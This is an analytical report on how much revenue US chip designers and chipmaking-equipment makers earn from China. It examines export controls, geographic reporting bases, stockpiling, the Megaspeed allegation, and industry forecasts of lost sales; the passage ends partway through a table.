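# China's share of revenue at US chip and chip-equipment companies

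## What the China revenue share measures

American companies lead in chip design and chipmaking equipment, and have sold heavily to China in both. Chip designers such as Nvidia, whose processors train and run large AI models, leave manufacturing to other companies' factories, called fabs, which buy their machines from toolmakers. Three of the biggest toolmakers are American: Applied Materials and Lam Research, whose machines deposit and etch thin layers of material on silicon wafers, and KLA, whose machines inspect and measure the result. Each of these companies publishes a table of its revenue by country or region. A company's China revenue share is the China line in that table as a percentage of the total. The share has often been between a quarter and two fifths, and it is cited in almost every argument about the cost of US export controls.

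People who study AI strategy cite the figure because US export controls are meant to limit the computing power China can buy or build. They read the share as a measure of what the controls cost American companies.

An export control forbids a sale unless the government licenses it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules for chips. Until 2022 it worked mostly by naming individual Chinese companies, Huawei among them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the broader rules that followed, and four dates matter here:

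- October 2022: the Bureau put advanced AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, under licence requirements for China. The rules caught Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links between chips.
- October 2023: the Bureau changed its thresholds to catch those versions too, and added detail to the equipment rules. Nvidia then designed the H20, a cut-down H100.
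- December 2024: the Bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors depend on, and to more chipmaking tools. It also added 140 organisations to its Entity List of buyers who need a licence.
- April 2025: the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence as well. Nvidia (2025) dates the notice to 9 April and took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use.

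Throughout the period of the controls, toolmakers could still sell China most equipment for legacy chips (those made with older processes), and Nvidia could still sell gaming cards that fell below the thresholds. A company's China revenue share includes both these permitted sales and the forbidden ones, so even on the day before a control takes effect, it overstates the current sales that the control affects.

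### The share, lost revenue, market share and profit

The definition is short:

The China revenue share is the percentage of a company's total revenue in a given period that the company attributes to China.

The China revenue share can fall even when revenue from China grows, if total revenue grows faster. For the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $7.9 billion from customers headquartered in China, nearly twice the $4.0 billion of a year earlier. The share slipped from 8.5% to 8.2% because sales elsewhere more than doubled. Because of this denominator effect, a reader who sees only the two percentages will conclude that little changed in China.

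Lost revenue, unlike the China revenue share, is the sales a company would have made without a control minus the sales it did make. The first number has to be estimated, because it depends on how fast Chinese demand would have grown, whether Chinese buyers would have switched to domestic suppliers anyway, and whether the company found other customers for the same goods. As a small example of what economists would call replacement demand, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20 chips to an unrestricted customer outside China in the quarter after the licence requirement, and reversed $180 million of what it had written off. The $4.5 billion charge does not measure lost revenue either, since it values stranded stock and commitments and leaves out the sales that might have followed.

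Market share, by contrast, is the fraction of all spending in a market that goes to one supplier or one country's suppliers. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that US restrictions had cut the company's share of the Chinese market nearly in half, according to a CNBC report cited by the Congressional Research Service. Even if he was right, that figure alone doesn't show how Nvidia's sales in China changed in dollars, because a supplier can lose half its share of a market that has tripled and still sell more there than before.

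Profit pays for research and dividends, and is arguably what shareholders and policymakers should care about. Nvidia publishes operating income for its two product segments but only revenue for its geographic regions, so China's share of its profit can't be calculated from its accounts. A fifth of revenue might be a tenth of profit if its Chinese sales have lower margins than the rest, or more than a fifth if they have higher margins.

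### Three ways to place a sale

A sale can often be assigned to more than one country. Suppose a Chinese internet company orders processors through its Singapore office for a data centre in Malaysia. The sale counts as Singapore revenue if it is assigned by billing location, Malaysia revenue if by shipping destination, and China revenue if by the location of the buyer's headquarters.

The four main companies do not all assign revenue to countries on the same basis. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its annual report for the year to January 2026, assigns revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. The three toolmakers assign it by where their machines go. Lam Research uses the location of the customer's facilities, according to the note *Segment, Geographic Information, and Major Customers* in its report for the year to June 2025. KLA uses the ship-to location, according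 to its note *Segment Reporting and Geographic Information*. Applied Materials has also reported revenue by the location of the customer facilities to which it ships. Comparing Nvidia's China revenue share with Lam's therefore means comparing sales to Chinese companies with sales to factories in China.

Toolmakers sell much more to plants in China than to Chinese companies, because foreign companies, including the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, own some of the fabs there. An etching machine that Lam delivers to one of these two companies' plants in China is Chinese revenue in Lam's accounts, but would be Korean revenue under Nvidia's method. According to the Congressional Research Service, the October 2023 US rules made some exceptions for facilities in China without majority Chinese ownership. Samsung and SK Hynix also had standing authorisations to receive equipment without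 separate licences, until the Bureau of Industry and Security revoked them with effect from the end of 2025. Part of a toolmaker's China revenue share therefore came from customers that were temporarily exempt from some US restrictions.

The two groups of customers can also move in opposite directions. Rivkin's *LAM Research (LRCX:NASDAQ)*, a broker's summary of Lam's results for the quarter to June 2026, puts China at 26% of revenue, down from 34% in the March quarter. It reports that sales to domestic customers fell while sales to multinationals grew. Sales to Chinese-owned fabs therefore did worse than Lam's total China revenue, but the total doesn't show by how much.

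Chip designers have a related problem. Qualcomm, which designs processors and modems for phones, for years assigned chip revenue to the country of delivery, usually where its customer assembled the phones. A chip delivered to a Korean brand's assembly plant in China counted as Chinese revenue, even if the phone was sold in Europe. If an export control stopped deliveries of that chip to China, the Korean brand might assemble the phone in Vietnam instead, and Qualcomm might lose no revenue.

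Customs statistics are independent of company reports, but they don't measure the same thing as revenue. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China were $4.2 billion in 2024, according to Census data quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Lam alone attributed $6.3 billion of revenue to China in its fiscal year to June 2024. The customs figure excludes sales through third countries and equipment that American toolmakers build abroad. KLA, for example, lists manufacturing plants in Germany, Israel, Singapore and China. Revenue also includes servicing, which equipment export figures don't count.

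### Nvidia's change of basis in 2025

Until the middle of 2025 Nvidia reported revenue by customers' billing location. For the quarter to July 2025 it reported $10.2 billion from Singapore, which was 22% of its revenue and far more than it reported from China. Nvidia explained in a footnote that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing and that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". It added that over 99% of the revenue from export-controlled data centre processors billed to Singapore came from orders by US-based customers.

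Nvidia's next quarterly filing no longer listed Singapore separately. The company had switched to the headquarters basis, which it said gave "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". It also restated earlier periods to match, so the July 2025 quarter has two sets of geographic figures.

| Quarter to July 2025 | Billing basis | Headquarters basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $23.5 billion (50%) | $32.9 billion (70%) |
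| Singapore | $10.2 billion (22%) | no separate line |
| Taiwan | $8.5 billion (18%) | $8.9 billion (19%) |
| China, including Hong Kong | $2.8 billion (5.9%) | $4.0 billion (8.5%) |
| Other | $1.8 billion (4%) | $1.0 billion (2%) |
| Total | $46.7 billion | $46.7 billion |

Most of the Singapore revenue moved to the United States line, which fits the footnote. China's line grew by 44%. The difference is even wider for the three months to April 2025, most of which passed before the H20 licence requirement. Subtracting the July quarter from the half-year totals in Nvidia's two filings gives a China revenue share of 12.5% by billing location and 21.9% by customer headquarters.

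The headquarters figure is probably the better guide to how much Nvidia depends on Chinese companies, but it doesn't reliably show how many chips go to China. It is based on where Nvidia's direct customers have their headquarters, and many of those customers are server builders that sell to others. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data centre revenue from its Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026 came from end customers based in the United States and Europe. The note has no breakdown of the remaining 24%, some of which may have been for Chinese users.

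An error in the opposite direction is also likely. In August 2026 Nvidia's forecast for its next quarter assumed no data centre compute revenue from China, where "compute" means processors, not networking gear. Yet it had just booked that $7.9 billion from customers headquartered there. Nvidia's worldwide sales of everything outside data centres, such as gaming cards, were $7.2 billion, so at least $0.7 billion of the China revenue, and surely a good deal more, came from data centre products. Some of that may be networking gear, and some may be processors that Chinese companies bought for use abroad. The published tables do not separate them.

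### Megaspeed and the limits of attribution

Every basis for assigning revenue to a country relies on the customer's paperwork. If a buyer outside China secretly passes chips on to China, the revenue is still counted under another country. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was one of Nvidia's largest buyers in Asia, is relevant for this reason.

The technology news site The Information has reported that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary moved at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China, in breach of US export rules. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and Huang has said there is no evidence of anyone smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Rogelberg (2026) reports both the allegation and the denials in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*.

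US investigators have not published a finding. The Department of Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (16 November 2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, that Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, and that no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed were known as of 11 November. Lawmakers and states have since begun asking whether Nvidia itself skirted the export rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (25 November 2026).

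The timing has drawn attention to the accounts because Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in June 2025 and then dropped the Singapore line from its filing for the quarter to October. Shiva Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, told Rogelberg that public information cannot settle whether the two are connected. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices company accounts, has reportedly opened an early-stage inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, says it is unclear whether the inquiry is connected to the geographic change. The change raised China's reported share, so making China look smaller seems an unlikely purpose, but it also removed the one line that invited questions about Singapore.

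Nvidia's 99% footnote implies that less than $200 million of the controlled processors it billed to Singapore in the half-year to July 2025 were for customers based outside the US. Any large sales to Megaspeed would have had to occur in an earlier period, be invoiced in another country, or go through a US-based server maker whose orders counted as American.

The allegation would change Nvidia's China revenue share less than the choice of basis does. If Nvidia received the full $7.5 billion, all of it within the three fiscal years to January 2026, and none of it is already counted as China revenue, then counting it there would raise the company's China share for those three years combined from 14.0% to 15.8% on the headquarters basis.

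## What company accounts show from 2019 to 2026

China's share of revenue at Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA peaked after the October 2022 controls, but its share at Nvidia had begun to fall before them. The table gives China revenue in billions of dollars for seven fiscal years, with the share in brackets.

| Fiscal year | Nvidia (ends January, billing basis) | Applied Materials (ends October) | Lam Research (ends June) | KLA (ends June) |
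|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.8 (24%) | 4.3 (29%) | 2.1 (22%) | 1.2 (27%) |
| 2020 | 2.7 (25%) | 5.5 (32%) | 3.1 (31%) | 1.5 (25%) |
| 2021 | 3.9 (23%) | 7.5 (33%) | 5.1 (35%) | 1.8 (26%) |
| 2022 | 7.1 (26%) | 7.3 (28%) | 5.3 (31%) | 2.7 (29%) |
| 2023 | 5.8 (21%) | 7.2 (27%) | 4.5 (26%) | 2.8 (27%) |
| 2024 | 10.3 (17%) | 10.1 (37%) | 6.3 (42%) | 4.2 (43%) |
| 2025 | 17.1 (13%) | 8.5 (30%) | 6.3 (34%) | 4.0 (33%) |

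The figures come from the companies' annual reports, except Applied's last two years, which come from its results announcement, Applied Materials (2025). Lam's and KLA's dollar amounts are the reported percentage multiplied by total revenue, so they may be off by up to $0.1 billion. Nvidia's column stops at the last year the company reported revenue by billing location, because its later figures, based on customers' headquarters, are not comparable.

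The companies' fiscal years cover different months. Nvidia's fiscal 2023 is roughly calendar 2022, so the October 2022 export controls affected only its last few months. Applied Materials' fiscal 2023 began about three weeks after the controls did.

### Why the toolmakers' share rose after October 2022

The three toolmakers together earned about 27% of their revenue in China in fiscal 2023 and about 40% in fiscal 2024. Their sales there rose from $14.6 billion to $20.6 billion despite export controls.

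Bank of America's analysts found a similar jump in quarterly figures for Lam, KLA, Applied and the Dutch toolmaker ASML, which is subject to Dutch export rules as well as American ones. China accounted for 17% of the four companies' combined revenue in the fourth quarter of 2022 and 41% in the first quarter of 2024, NBC DFW reports. The increase is smaller when measured from a full year, because China's share was unusually low in the fourth quarter of 2022, immediately after the October rules.

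Stockpiling is the usual explanation. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, collected the China revenue that the big toolmakers report in their filings. It concludes that Chinese chipmakers most likely bought early because they expected tighter rules. They had good reason to expect them, since the US government had said it would update the controls every year. Huawei had earlier stockpiled several years' supply of American chips.

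The best evidence that Chinese customers were stockpiling tools comes from the companies that sold them. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese buyers would probably cut back soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. In August a Lam executive described several years of "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers. CSIS infers that many of the tools were still waiting to be installed.

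Stockpiling can't explain all of these purchases. The controls still allowed sales of most equipment for legacy chips, and Chinese companies were building legacy fabs with heavy state support. A fab that ordered etching machines to use the next year was adding capacity, even if fear of new rules made it order sooner. If buyers were mainly adding capacity, sales should have held up for as long as the building continued, whereas sales driven mainly by stockpiling should have dropped sharply once the warehouses were full.

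In fiscal 2025, the three toolmakers' sales in China fell about 9% to $18.8 billion but remained well above their fiscal 2023 level. That looks more like continued factory building than a drop after stockpiling. But the US tightened its export rules again in December 2024, which gave Chinese buyers another reason to stockpile, and company accounts do not show whether the machines are in use.

Part of the rise came from falling sales outside China. Memory-chip makers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023, and Lam, which sells heavily to them, had its revenue outside China fall from about $12.9 billion in fiscal 2023 to $8.6 billion in fiscal 2024. If those sales had held steady, China's share of Lam's revenue would have risen from 26% to about 33% instead of 42%, so weak sales in other countries account for more than half of the increase.

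According to their annual reports, China's share of revenue fell at both Applied and Lam in fiscal 2022 and again in fiscal 2023, so their sales grew faster elsewhere than in China in those years. This contradicts CSIS's claim that the three American companies' Chinese revenue grew faster than their revenue in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. CSIS's broader finding, that Chinese sales were much higher after the controls than before, still holds.

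### Why the share fell in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, the AI boom had led chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States to buy equipment for making advanced processors and memory. Toolmakers are not allowed to sell most of this equipment to China. China's share of their revenue fell, but at two of the companies the fall is a poor measure of how sales to China changed.

The figures for Applied below are from Applied Materials' *Form 8-K* (2026), which reported its July results. For Lam, the 2026 China figure and both shares are from EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026).

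| Quarter | Sales in China | Sales elsewhere | China revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied, July 2025 | $2.55 billion | $4.75 billion | 35% |
| Applied, July 2026 | $2.51 billion | $6.61 billion | 28% |
| Lam, September 2025 | $2.28 billion | $3.04 billion | 43% |
| Lam, September 2026 | $2.89 billion | $5.33 billion | 35% |

Applied's sales in China barely changed between the two July quarters, falling by about $40 million, while its sales elsewhere grew by 39%. That growth accounts for nearly all of the seven-point fall in China's share of its revenue. Without it, the share would have fallen by less than half a point.

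Lam's quarterly sales in China rose by more than 25% from a year earlier, but China's share of its revenue fell by eight percentage points because sales elsewhere grew faster. If sales elsewhere had been flat, the share would have risen to about 49%.

China's share of Applied Materials' revenue fell from 37% in fiscal 2024 to 30% in fiscal 2025, both because sales in China fell and because sales elsewhere grew. Chinese sales dropped by $1.6 billion, or 16%, while total revenue grew by 4%. If sales outside China had stayed flat, China's share would still have fallen to 33%, so lower sales in China account for a bit more than half of the decline.

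Single quarters can also mislead because fabs buy tools in large batches, and one customer's schedule can move a quarter's figure. People can usually find a quarter that makes China look important or unimportant. Lam's China revenue share fell to 26% in the June quarter of 2026, then rose back to 35% in the September quarter. Applied's share peaked at 45% in the first quarter of fiscal 2024, according to Asianet Newsable, eight points above its full-year figure.

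Applied's revenue has kept growing since July, rising 53% from a year earlier to $10.41 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). Kwon (2026), in *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑*, puts revenue for the full fiscal year at $34.45 billion. To keep China's share of its revenue at the 29% of a year earlier, Applied would have needed about $3.0 billion of Chinese sales in the October quarter, an increase of about $1 billion.

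### Nvidia from the A800 to the H200

China's share of Nvidia's revenue, by billing location, fell from 26% in fiscal 2022 to 13% in fiscal 2025. Nvidia's Chinese revenue more than doubled over that period, from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion, but its sales of AI processors elsewhere grew even faster.

The controls still had an effect, though the annual figures partly hide it. Nvidia said that China and the other restricted destinations had supplied 20 to 25% of its data centre revenue before the October 2023 rules. For the quarter to January 2024, the first full quarter under those rules, it said China's share was a mid-single-digit percentage. Its sales to China recovered in dollar terms once it could offer the H20.

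The licence requirement of April 2025 then closed that route and led to the $4.5 billion charge. In August 2025 the US government agreed to license the H20 again, on the understanding that it would receive 15% of the revenue. But Nvidia said it sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter to October 2025, and attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors. Chinese authorities had been discouraging companies from buying the chip, so by late 2025 a US licence was no longer enough to restore sales.

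In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip of the same Hopper generation. This time the government's cut was 25%, taken as a tariff. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect it, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips had to take that route.

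Deliveries of H200s to China began slowly. Kuai Keji's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a Chinese technology news item, reports that the United States had approved up to 100,000 H200s for each Chinese buyer, but that ByteDance and Tencent, two of the largest, had received only about 10,000 each. Technopolis News reports that China was refusing most deliveries. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing preferred to build demand for domestic chips.

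Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Data centre revenue was $89.0 billion, so the shipments were worth less than $0.9 billion. At least $7 billion of Nvidia's $7.9 billion in China revenue that quarter therefore came from sources other than the H200, the licensed chip at the centre of the political argument. Stopping H200 sales to China would have put at risk at most about a ninth of that China revenue.

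Nvidia did better in China the next quarter. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caixin, reports Kress's figure of $2.4 billion for licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October. That was about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion. These sales were worth less to Nvidia than ordinary sales of the same size because the government took a cut, which was about $0.6 billion if the tariff applied to the full price and Nvidia bore all of it.

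Kress announced those results on 17 November 2026 as interim chief executive, since Jensen Huang had resigned five days earlier over his personal conduct. She said Nvidia would ship no more licensed Hopper products to China and that its guidance included no revenue from them. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November after pressure from Trump. Huang has long argued for selling more to China, so he may want to reverse the decision, but China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026) mentions no resumption of shipments. It describes tighter licensing of some advanced chips and says some Chinese customers had cancelled or delayed orders after Huang left. The United States put Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary on its trade blacklist on the day Huang returned.

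Rules issued on 16 November may matter more to Nvidia than the end of H200 sales. They bar advanced US chips from data centres outside China that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rules to reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to Technopolis News. Kress said that a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect total revenue. Nvidia's China revenue excludes purchases by owners of such data centres based in Malaysia or Singapore, so it does not include all the sales affected by the rules.

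### The companies' own estimates of lost sales

Soon after the October 2022 rules, the toolmakers told investors how much they expected to lose. Lam expected to lose $2.0 to $2.5 billion in calendar 2023, KLA $0.6 to $0.9 billion in the same year, and Applied up to $2.5 billion in its fiscal 2023. Such estimates start from deliveries and servicing that a company had planned for particular Chinese fabs but could no longer provide.

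The upper estimates add up to $5.9 billion, but the three companies' combined Chinese revenue fell by only about $0.7 billion from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2023, and a year later it was far higher. The estimates could still be right, since the companies may well have lost those orders and then sold other, permitted tools to other Chinese customers. But the loss from blocked orders was a poor guide to what would happen to their Chinese revenue.

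Nvidia's estimate of lost H20 sales is easier to check, because the licence requirement was sudden and concerned one product. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter to April 2025 before the requirement took effect. It said the requirement prevented another $2.5 billion of shipments that quarter and would cost it about $8.0 billion in sales in the July quarter. With that $8.0 billion added to Nvidia's actual July-quarter sales, China's share of its revenue by customer headquarters would have been about 22%, the same as in the April quarter. The estimate is therefore plausible for a single quarter, but multiplying it by four could overstate the annual loss, because Chinese companies bought few H20s once the chip was legal again.

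Applied's more recent estimate was much smaller. Particle.news' *Applied Materials Beats Q4, Lifts Outlook as China Curbs Darken 2026* reports an expected loss of about $600 million in fiscal 2026 from expanded export controls, and $110 million of products that Applied could not ship in the quarter to October 2025. The $600 million equals 7% of Applied's Chinese revenue in fiscal 2025 and 2% of its total revenue. China's share of total revenue was 30%, so using that share to estimate the loss from the controls would overstate Applied's own figure about fourteen times.

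Even the $600 million estimate was probably too high. It concerned a September 2025 rule that extended licence requirements to companies at least half owned by buyers on the Entity List. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year, a period covering nearly all of Applied's fiscal 2026.

In its filing for the September 2026 quarter, Lam warned investors that licence requirements had limited its access to China and reduced its revenue, EconoTimes reports. Lam said that the effect could grow and that foreign competitors could benefit, but it gave no figures. Its Chinese sales that quarter were more than 25% higher than a year earlier, though they might have been higher still without the controls.

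The accounts don't show how much more these companies would have sold to China without export controls. Between its July quarters of 2025 and 2026, Applied lost about $40 million of quarterly sales if Chinese demand would otherwise have stayed flat, or about $1.0 billion if its Chinese sales would have grown as fast as its sales elsewhere. The second assumption has some basis, because China has AI companies and chipmakers that want the same advanced tools as everyone else. But some of them would have bought Chinese machines anyway, and Applied's accounts don't show how many.

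Replacement demand also makes lost Chinese orders harder to see in a company's revenue. When a toolmaker has more orders than it can fill, a machine that it is not allowed to send to a Chinese fab can go to a Korean one, and its revenue may hardly change. Applied's revenue and operating income both reached records in the July 2026 quarter while its Chinese sales were flat, and its gross margin was higher than a year earlier. In a slump like the one in memory chips in 2023, the same lost order would have hurt much more.

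Some costs of the controls appear in the accounts as charges rather than lost revenue. In the nine months to July 2026, Applied Materials recorded a $253 million charge for a settlement with the Bureau over its compliance with export rules. The charge reduced profit directly and was more than two fifths of the sales the company had expected to lose in the whole fiscal year.

The companies know their order books better than any outsider, so their loss estimates deserve some weight, particularly over a quarter or two. They also have reasons to estimate high. Investors rarely complain when a company does better than it warned, and a large estimated loss helps when the company asks the government for looser rules.

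## Forecasts of the cost of losing China, and their use in lobbying

Company accounts leave out the sales that controls prevented, so much of the argument about cost relies on forecasts. The best-known forecasts share a chain of reasoning:

1. Controls stop US companies from selling to China.
2. No other customer buys the unsold goods, so revenue falls by the full amount of the lost sales.
3. Companies set their research budgets as a share of revenue, so research spending falls too.
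4. Foreign rivals make the sales instead, spend the proceeds on research and eventually take the technical lead.

The cost of losing China depends on what follows the lost sales, so the China revenue share may not measure it. Other demand can replace those sales. A profitable company can pay for research with money it would otherwise return to shareholders. And foreign rivals can't take the sales if their own governments forbid it.

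### Three forecasts from two models

In March 2020 the Boston Consulting Group published *How Restricting Trade with China Could End US Semiconductor Leadership*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for US chip companies, commissioned the study, though the consultants took sole responsibility for its conclusions. They modelled supply and demand for more than 30 product lines under two scenarios. In the milder one, the US government kept its existing restrictions on Chinese companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei. In the harsher one, all technology trade between the two countries stopped. The consultants concluded that in the harsher scenario South Korea would probably overtake the United States in chips within a few years, and China could lead in the long term.

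The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Costs of U.S.-China Economic Decoupling*, a fact sheet from the largest American business lobby, says the U.S. chip industry would lose $83 billion a year and 124,000 jobs if its sales to China fell to zero. The footnotes credit the Boston study for both figures, so they are not an independent estimate. But the job count is three times the consultants' own upper figure, probably because it includes jobs outside the chip industry.

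The fact sheet also puts Chinese purchases of US chips in 2019 at $70.5 billion, or 37% of US companies' chip sales. But it gives those companies 55% of a $418.3 billion world market, or about $230 billion. That would make China's share 31%, so even the starting share is uncertain by several percentage points.

The newest forecast is *Decoupling Risks*, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published in November 2025. It models full decoupling and three milder cases.

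| Forecast and scenario | Lost revenue | Lost research spending | Lost jobs in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group, 2020 restrictions stay | 16% within 3–5 years | not given | 15,000 to 40,000 across both scenarios |
| Boston Consulting Group, full decoupling | 37% within 3–5 years | $12 billion (30%) | see above |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, full decoupling | $83 billion a year | at least $12 billion | 124,000, probably including other industries |
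| ITIF, full decoupling | $77 billion in the first year (24%) | $14 billion (24%) | over 80,000 |
| ITIF, half of China sales lost | $38 billion (12%) | $7 billion | over 40,000 |
| ITIF, a quarter of China sales lost | $19 billion (6%) | $3 billion | about 20,000 |
| ITIF, Entity List only | $8 billion (2%) | $1 billion | over 8,000 |

### How ITIF gets its research figure

ITIF bases its forecast on a world chip market of $630.5 billion in 2024. China bought 24% of those chips, worth $151.3 billion, and US companies supplied just over half of what China bought, or $76.7 billion. In ITIF's full decoupling scenario, US companies lose all of those sales.

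The research figure takes one more multiplication. US chip companies spent 17.7% of their revenue on research in 2024, and 17.7% of $76.7 billion is $13.6 billion, which ITIF rounds to $14 billion. ITIF states this method openly. The consequence is that the 24% fall in research spending is just the China revenue share again. Suppose companies spend a fixed fraction r of revenue on research, and earn C in China out of R in total. They lose rC from a research budget of rR, and r cancels:

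rC ÷ rR = C ÷ R = $76.7 billion ÷ $318 billion = 24%

ITIF estimates job losses the same way, dividing the lost sales by revenue per employee, about $920,000. Employment therefore also falls by 24%, or some 83,000 of 345,000 jobs. ITIF then multiplies by 5.7 to get almost 500,000 further jobs lost elsewhere in the economy. The research and job losses are both calculated from the lost revenue, on the assumption that research and hiring move in strict proportion to sales.

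ITIF calls the fixed ratio conservative because it expects companies to cut research faster than their revenue falls. It is at least as plausible that research would take a larger share of revenue in a bad year, since a chip designer has to pay for its next generation of products whether or not it can sell them in China.

The model also leaves out the effect of lower research spending on product quality and later sales. ITIF argues in the text that US companies could fall behind, but it projects that the US share of the world market would recover from 37.8% five years after full decoupling to 39.5% after ten. The share recovers because ITIF projects the lost China sales to grow by less than 2% a year, while the world market grows by more than 5%. Under these assumptions, China would become less important to US chip companies each year even without controls.

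ITIF divides the $77 billion among other countries in proportion to their present market shares. South Korean companies gain $21 billion and Chinese companies only $9 billion. Most of the Korean gain is in memory chips, and it depends on the assumption that US companies hold the same share of the Chinese market for every type of chip, which ITIF acknowledges is a simplification. The estimate also leaves out production capacity. If Korean memory plants are already full, they can supply China only by turning away other customers, who might then buy from American companies.

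### Full decoupling and the controls adopted

The largest figures are all for full decoupling, which the United States has not attempted. US companies can still sell China most ordinary chips, including those for phones, cars and household goods. ITIF says that Washington has adopted only a limited set of controls. The $77 billion therefore doesn't measure the cost of those controls, although ITIF concludes from its model that the government should keep controls "to a minimum".

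ITIF's milder cases are closer to actual policy, but ITIF chose their percentages without deriving them from a particular rule. Its Entity List case assumes that US companies lose a tenth of their China sales, or 2.4% of their total revenue. For a similar case, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) forecast a loss nearly seven times as large. BCG probably expected many more Chinese customers to leave American suppliers, including customers that the restrictions did not name. BCG's forecast also covers a longer period, but that doesn't explain the difference, because ITIF's projected loss is still about 2% of revenue after five years.

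In 2020, Boston Consulting Group put the US share of the world chip market at 45 to 50%. Its milder scenario, whose forecast period has now ended, warned of an 8-point fall even if the restrictions stayed as they were. Washington tightened the restrictions, but the predicted fall did not happen. ITIF puts the US share at 50.4% in 2024, though the AI boom may have hidden some losses in China.

Forecasts can also be too low. Nvidia estimated its lost H20 sales at $8.0 billion for one quarter, more than the entire US chip industry would lose in a year under ITIF's Entity List scenario. A narrow control on a product in heavy demand can cost more than one that sounds much broader.

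### What CSET accepted and rejected

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, took a more mixed view in two papers that predate the October 2022 controls.

*U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) presents data on exports and licences but does not estimate what controls cost US companies. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019. Khan attributes the growth partly to looser rules. The US government took an important class of etching machines off its control list in 2016, and in 2018 companies filed only seven licence applications to export chipmaking equipment to China, all of which were approved. Khan adds that Chinese buyers may have been stockpiling and that Beijing was subsidising equipment purchases. Some of the China revenue that toolmakers later stood to lose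 had therefore grown under an unusually permissive policy.

The paper's case histories support both sides. In 2018 the United States put the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, ASML did the same, and executives at Japanese toolmakers said they would not sell to listed companies either. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019, and no foreign rival had stepped in to supply it. But when the United States barred Chinese supercomputing centres from buying Intel processors in 2015, the centres switched to Chinese-designed chips and built what was then the world's most powerful supercomputer.

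In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) recommended strict controls on advanced chipmaking tools but opposed broad controls on chips. Khan accepted most of the industry's argument about chips and cited the Boston study's claim that the US chip industry would decline if the United States alone imposed broad controls. Even licensing that usually ended in approval could do nearly as much damage, because delays and the fear of refusal would push customers towards foreign suppliers.

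Khan also repeats the consultants' finding that leading US chip companies' revenue fell by a median of 4 to 9% after the Huawei restrictions of May 2019. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because memory prices also fell in 2019, and Khan blames them for most of South Korea's loss of market share that year.

For tools, Khan argues that sales elsewhere would replace most of those lost in China, because the world needs the same number of chips wherever the fabs are. If China can't equip a new fab, someone will build the capacity in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States and buy much the same machines. Toolmakers would lose revenue for about two years and very little after that. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in 2020 that if the company could not ship to one customer, "we'll ship it to customer C and country D". Khan's argument holds only if the other countries that make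 the tools join the controls and China can't make the tools itself.

Nvidia and Applied Materials got fairly similar shares of their revenue from China at the time, but Khan expects a broad ban on chips to do lasting harm and a broad ban on tools to do mostly temporary harm.

Khan also estimated the toolmakers' losses, using gross margin (revenue minus the cost of making the goods) because a company that loses a sale also avoids the cost of building the machine. American, Japanese and Dutch companies expected about $12.5 billion of sales to Chinese fabs in 2021. At a 45% margin, losing all those sales would cost them $5.6 billion a year. The loss depends heavily on which fabs the controls cover. In the table, a lower number of nanometres means a more advanced process.

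| Fabs that can no longer buy tools | Part of China's fab-tool spending | Gross margin lost over two years |
|---|---|---|
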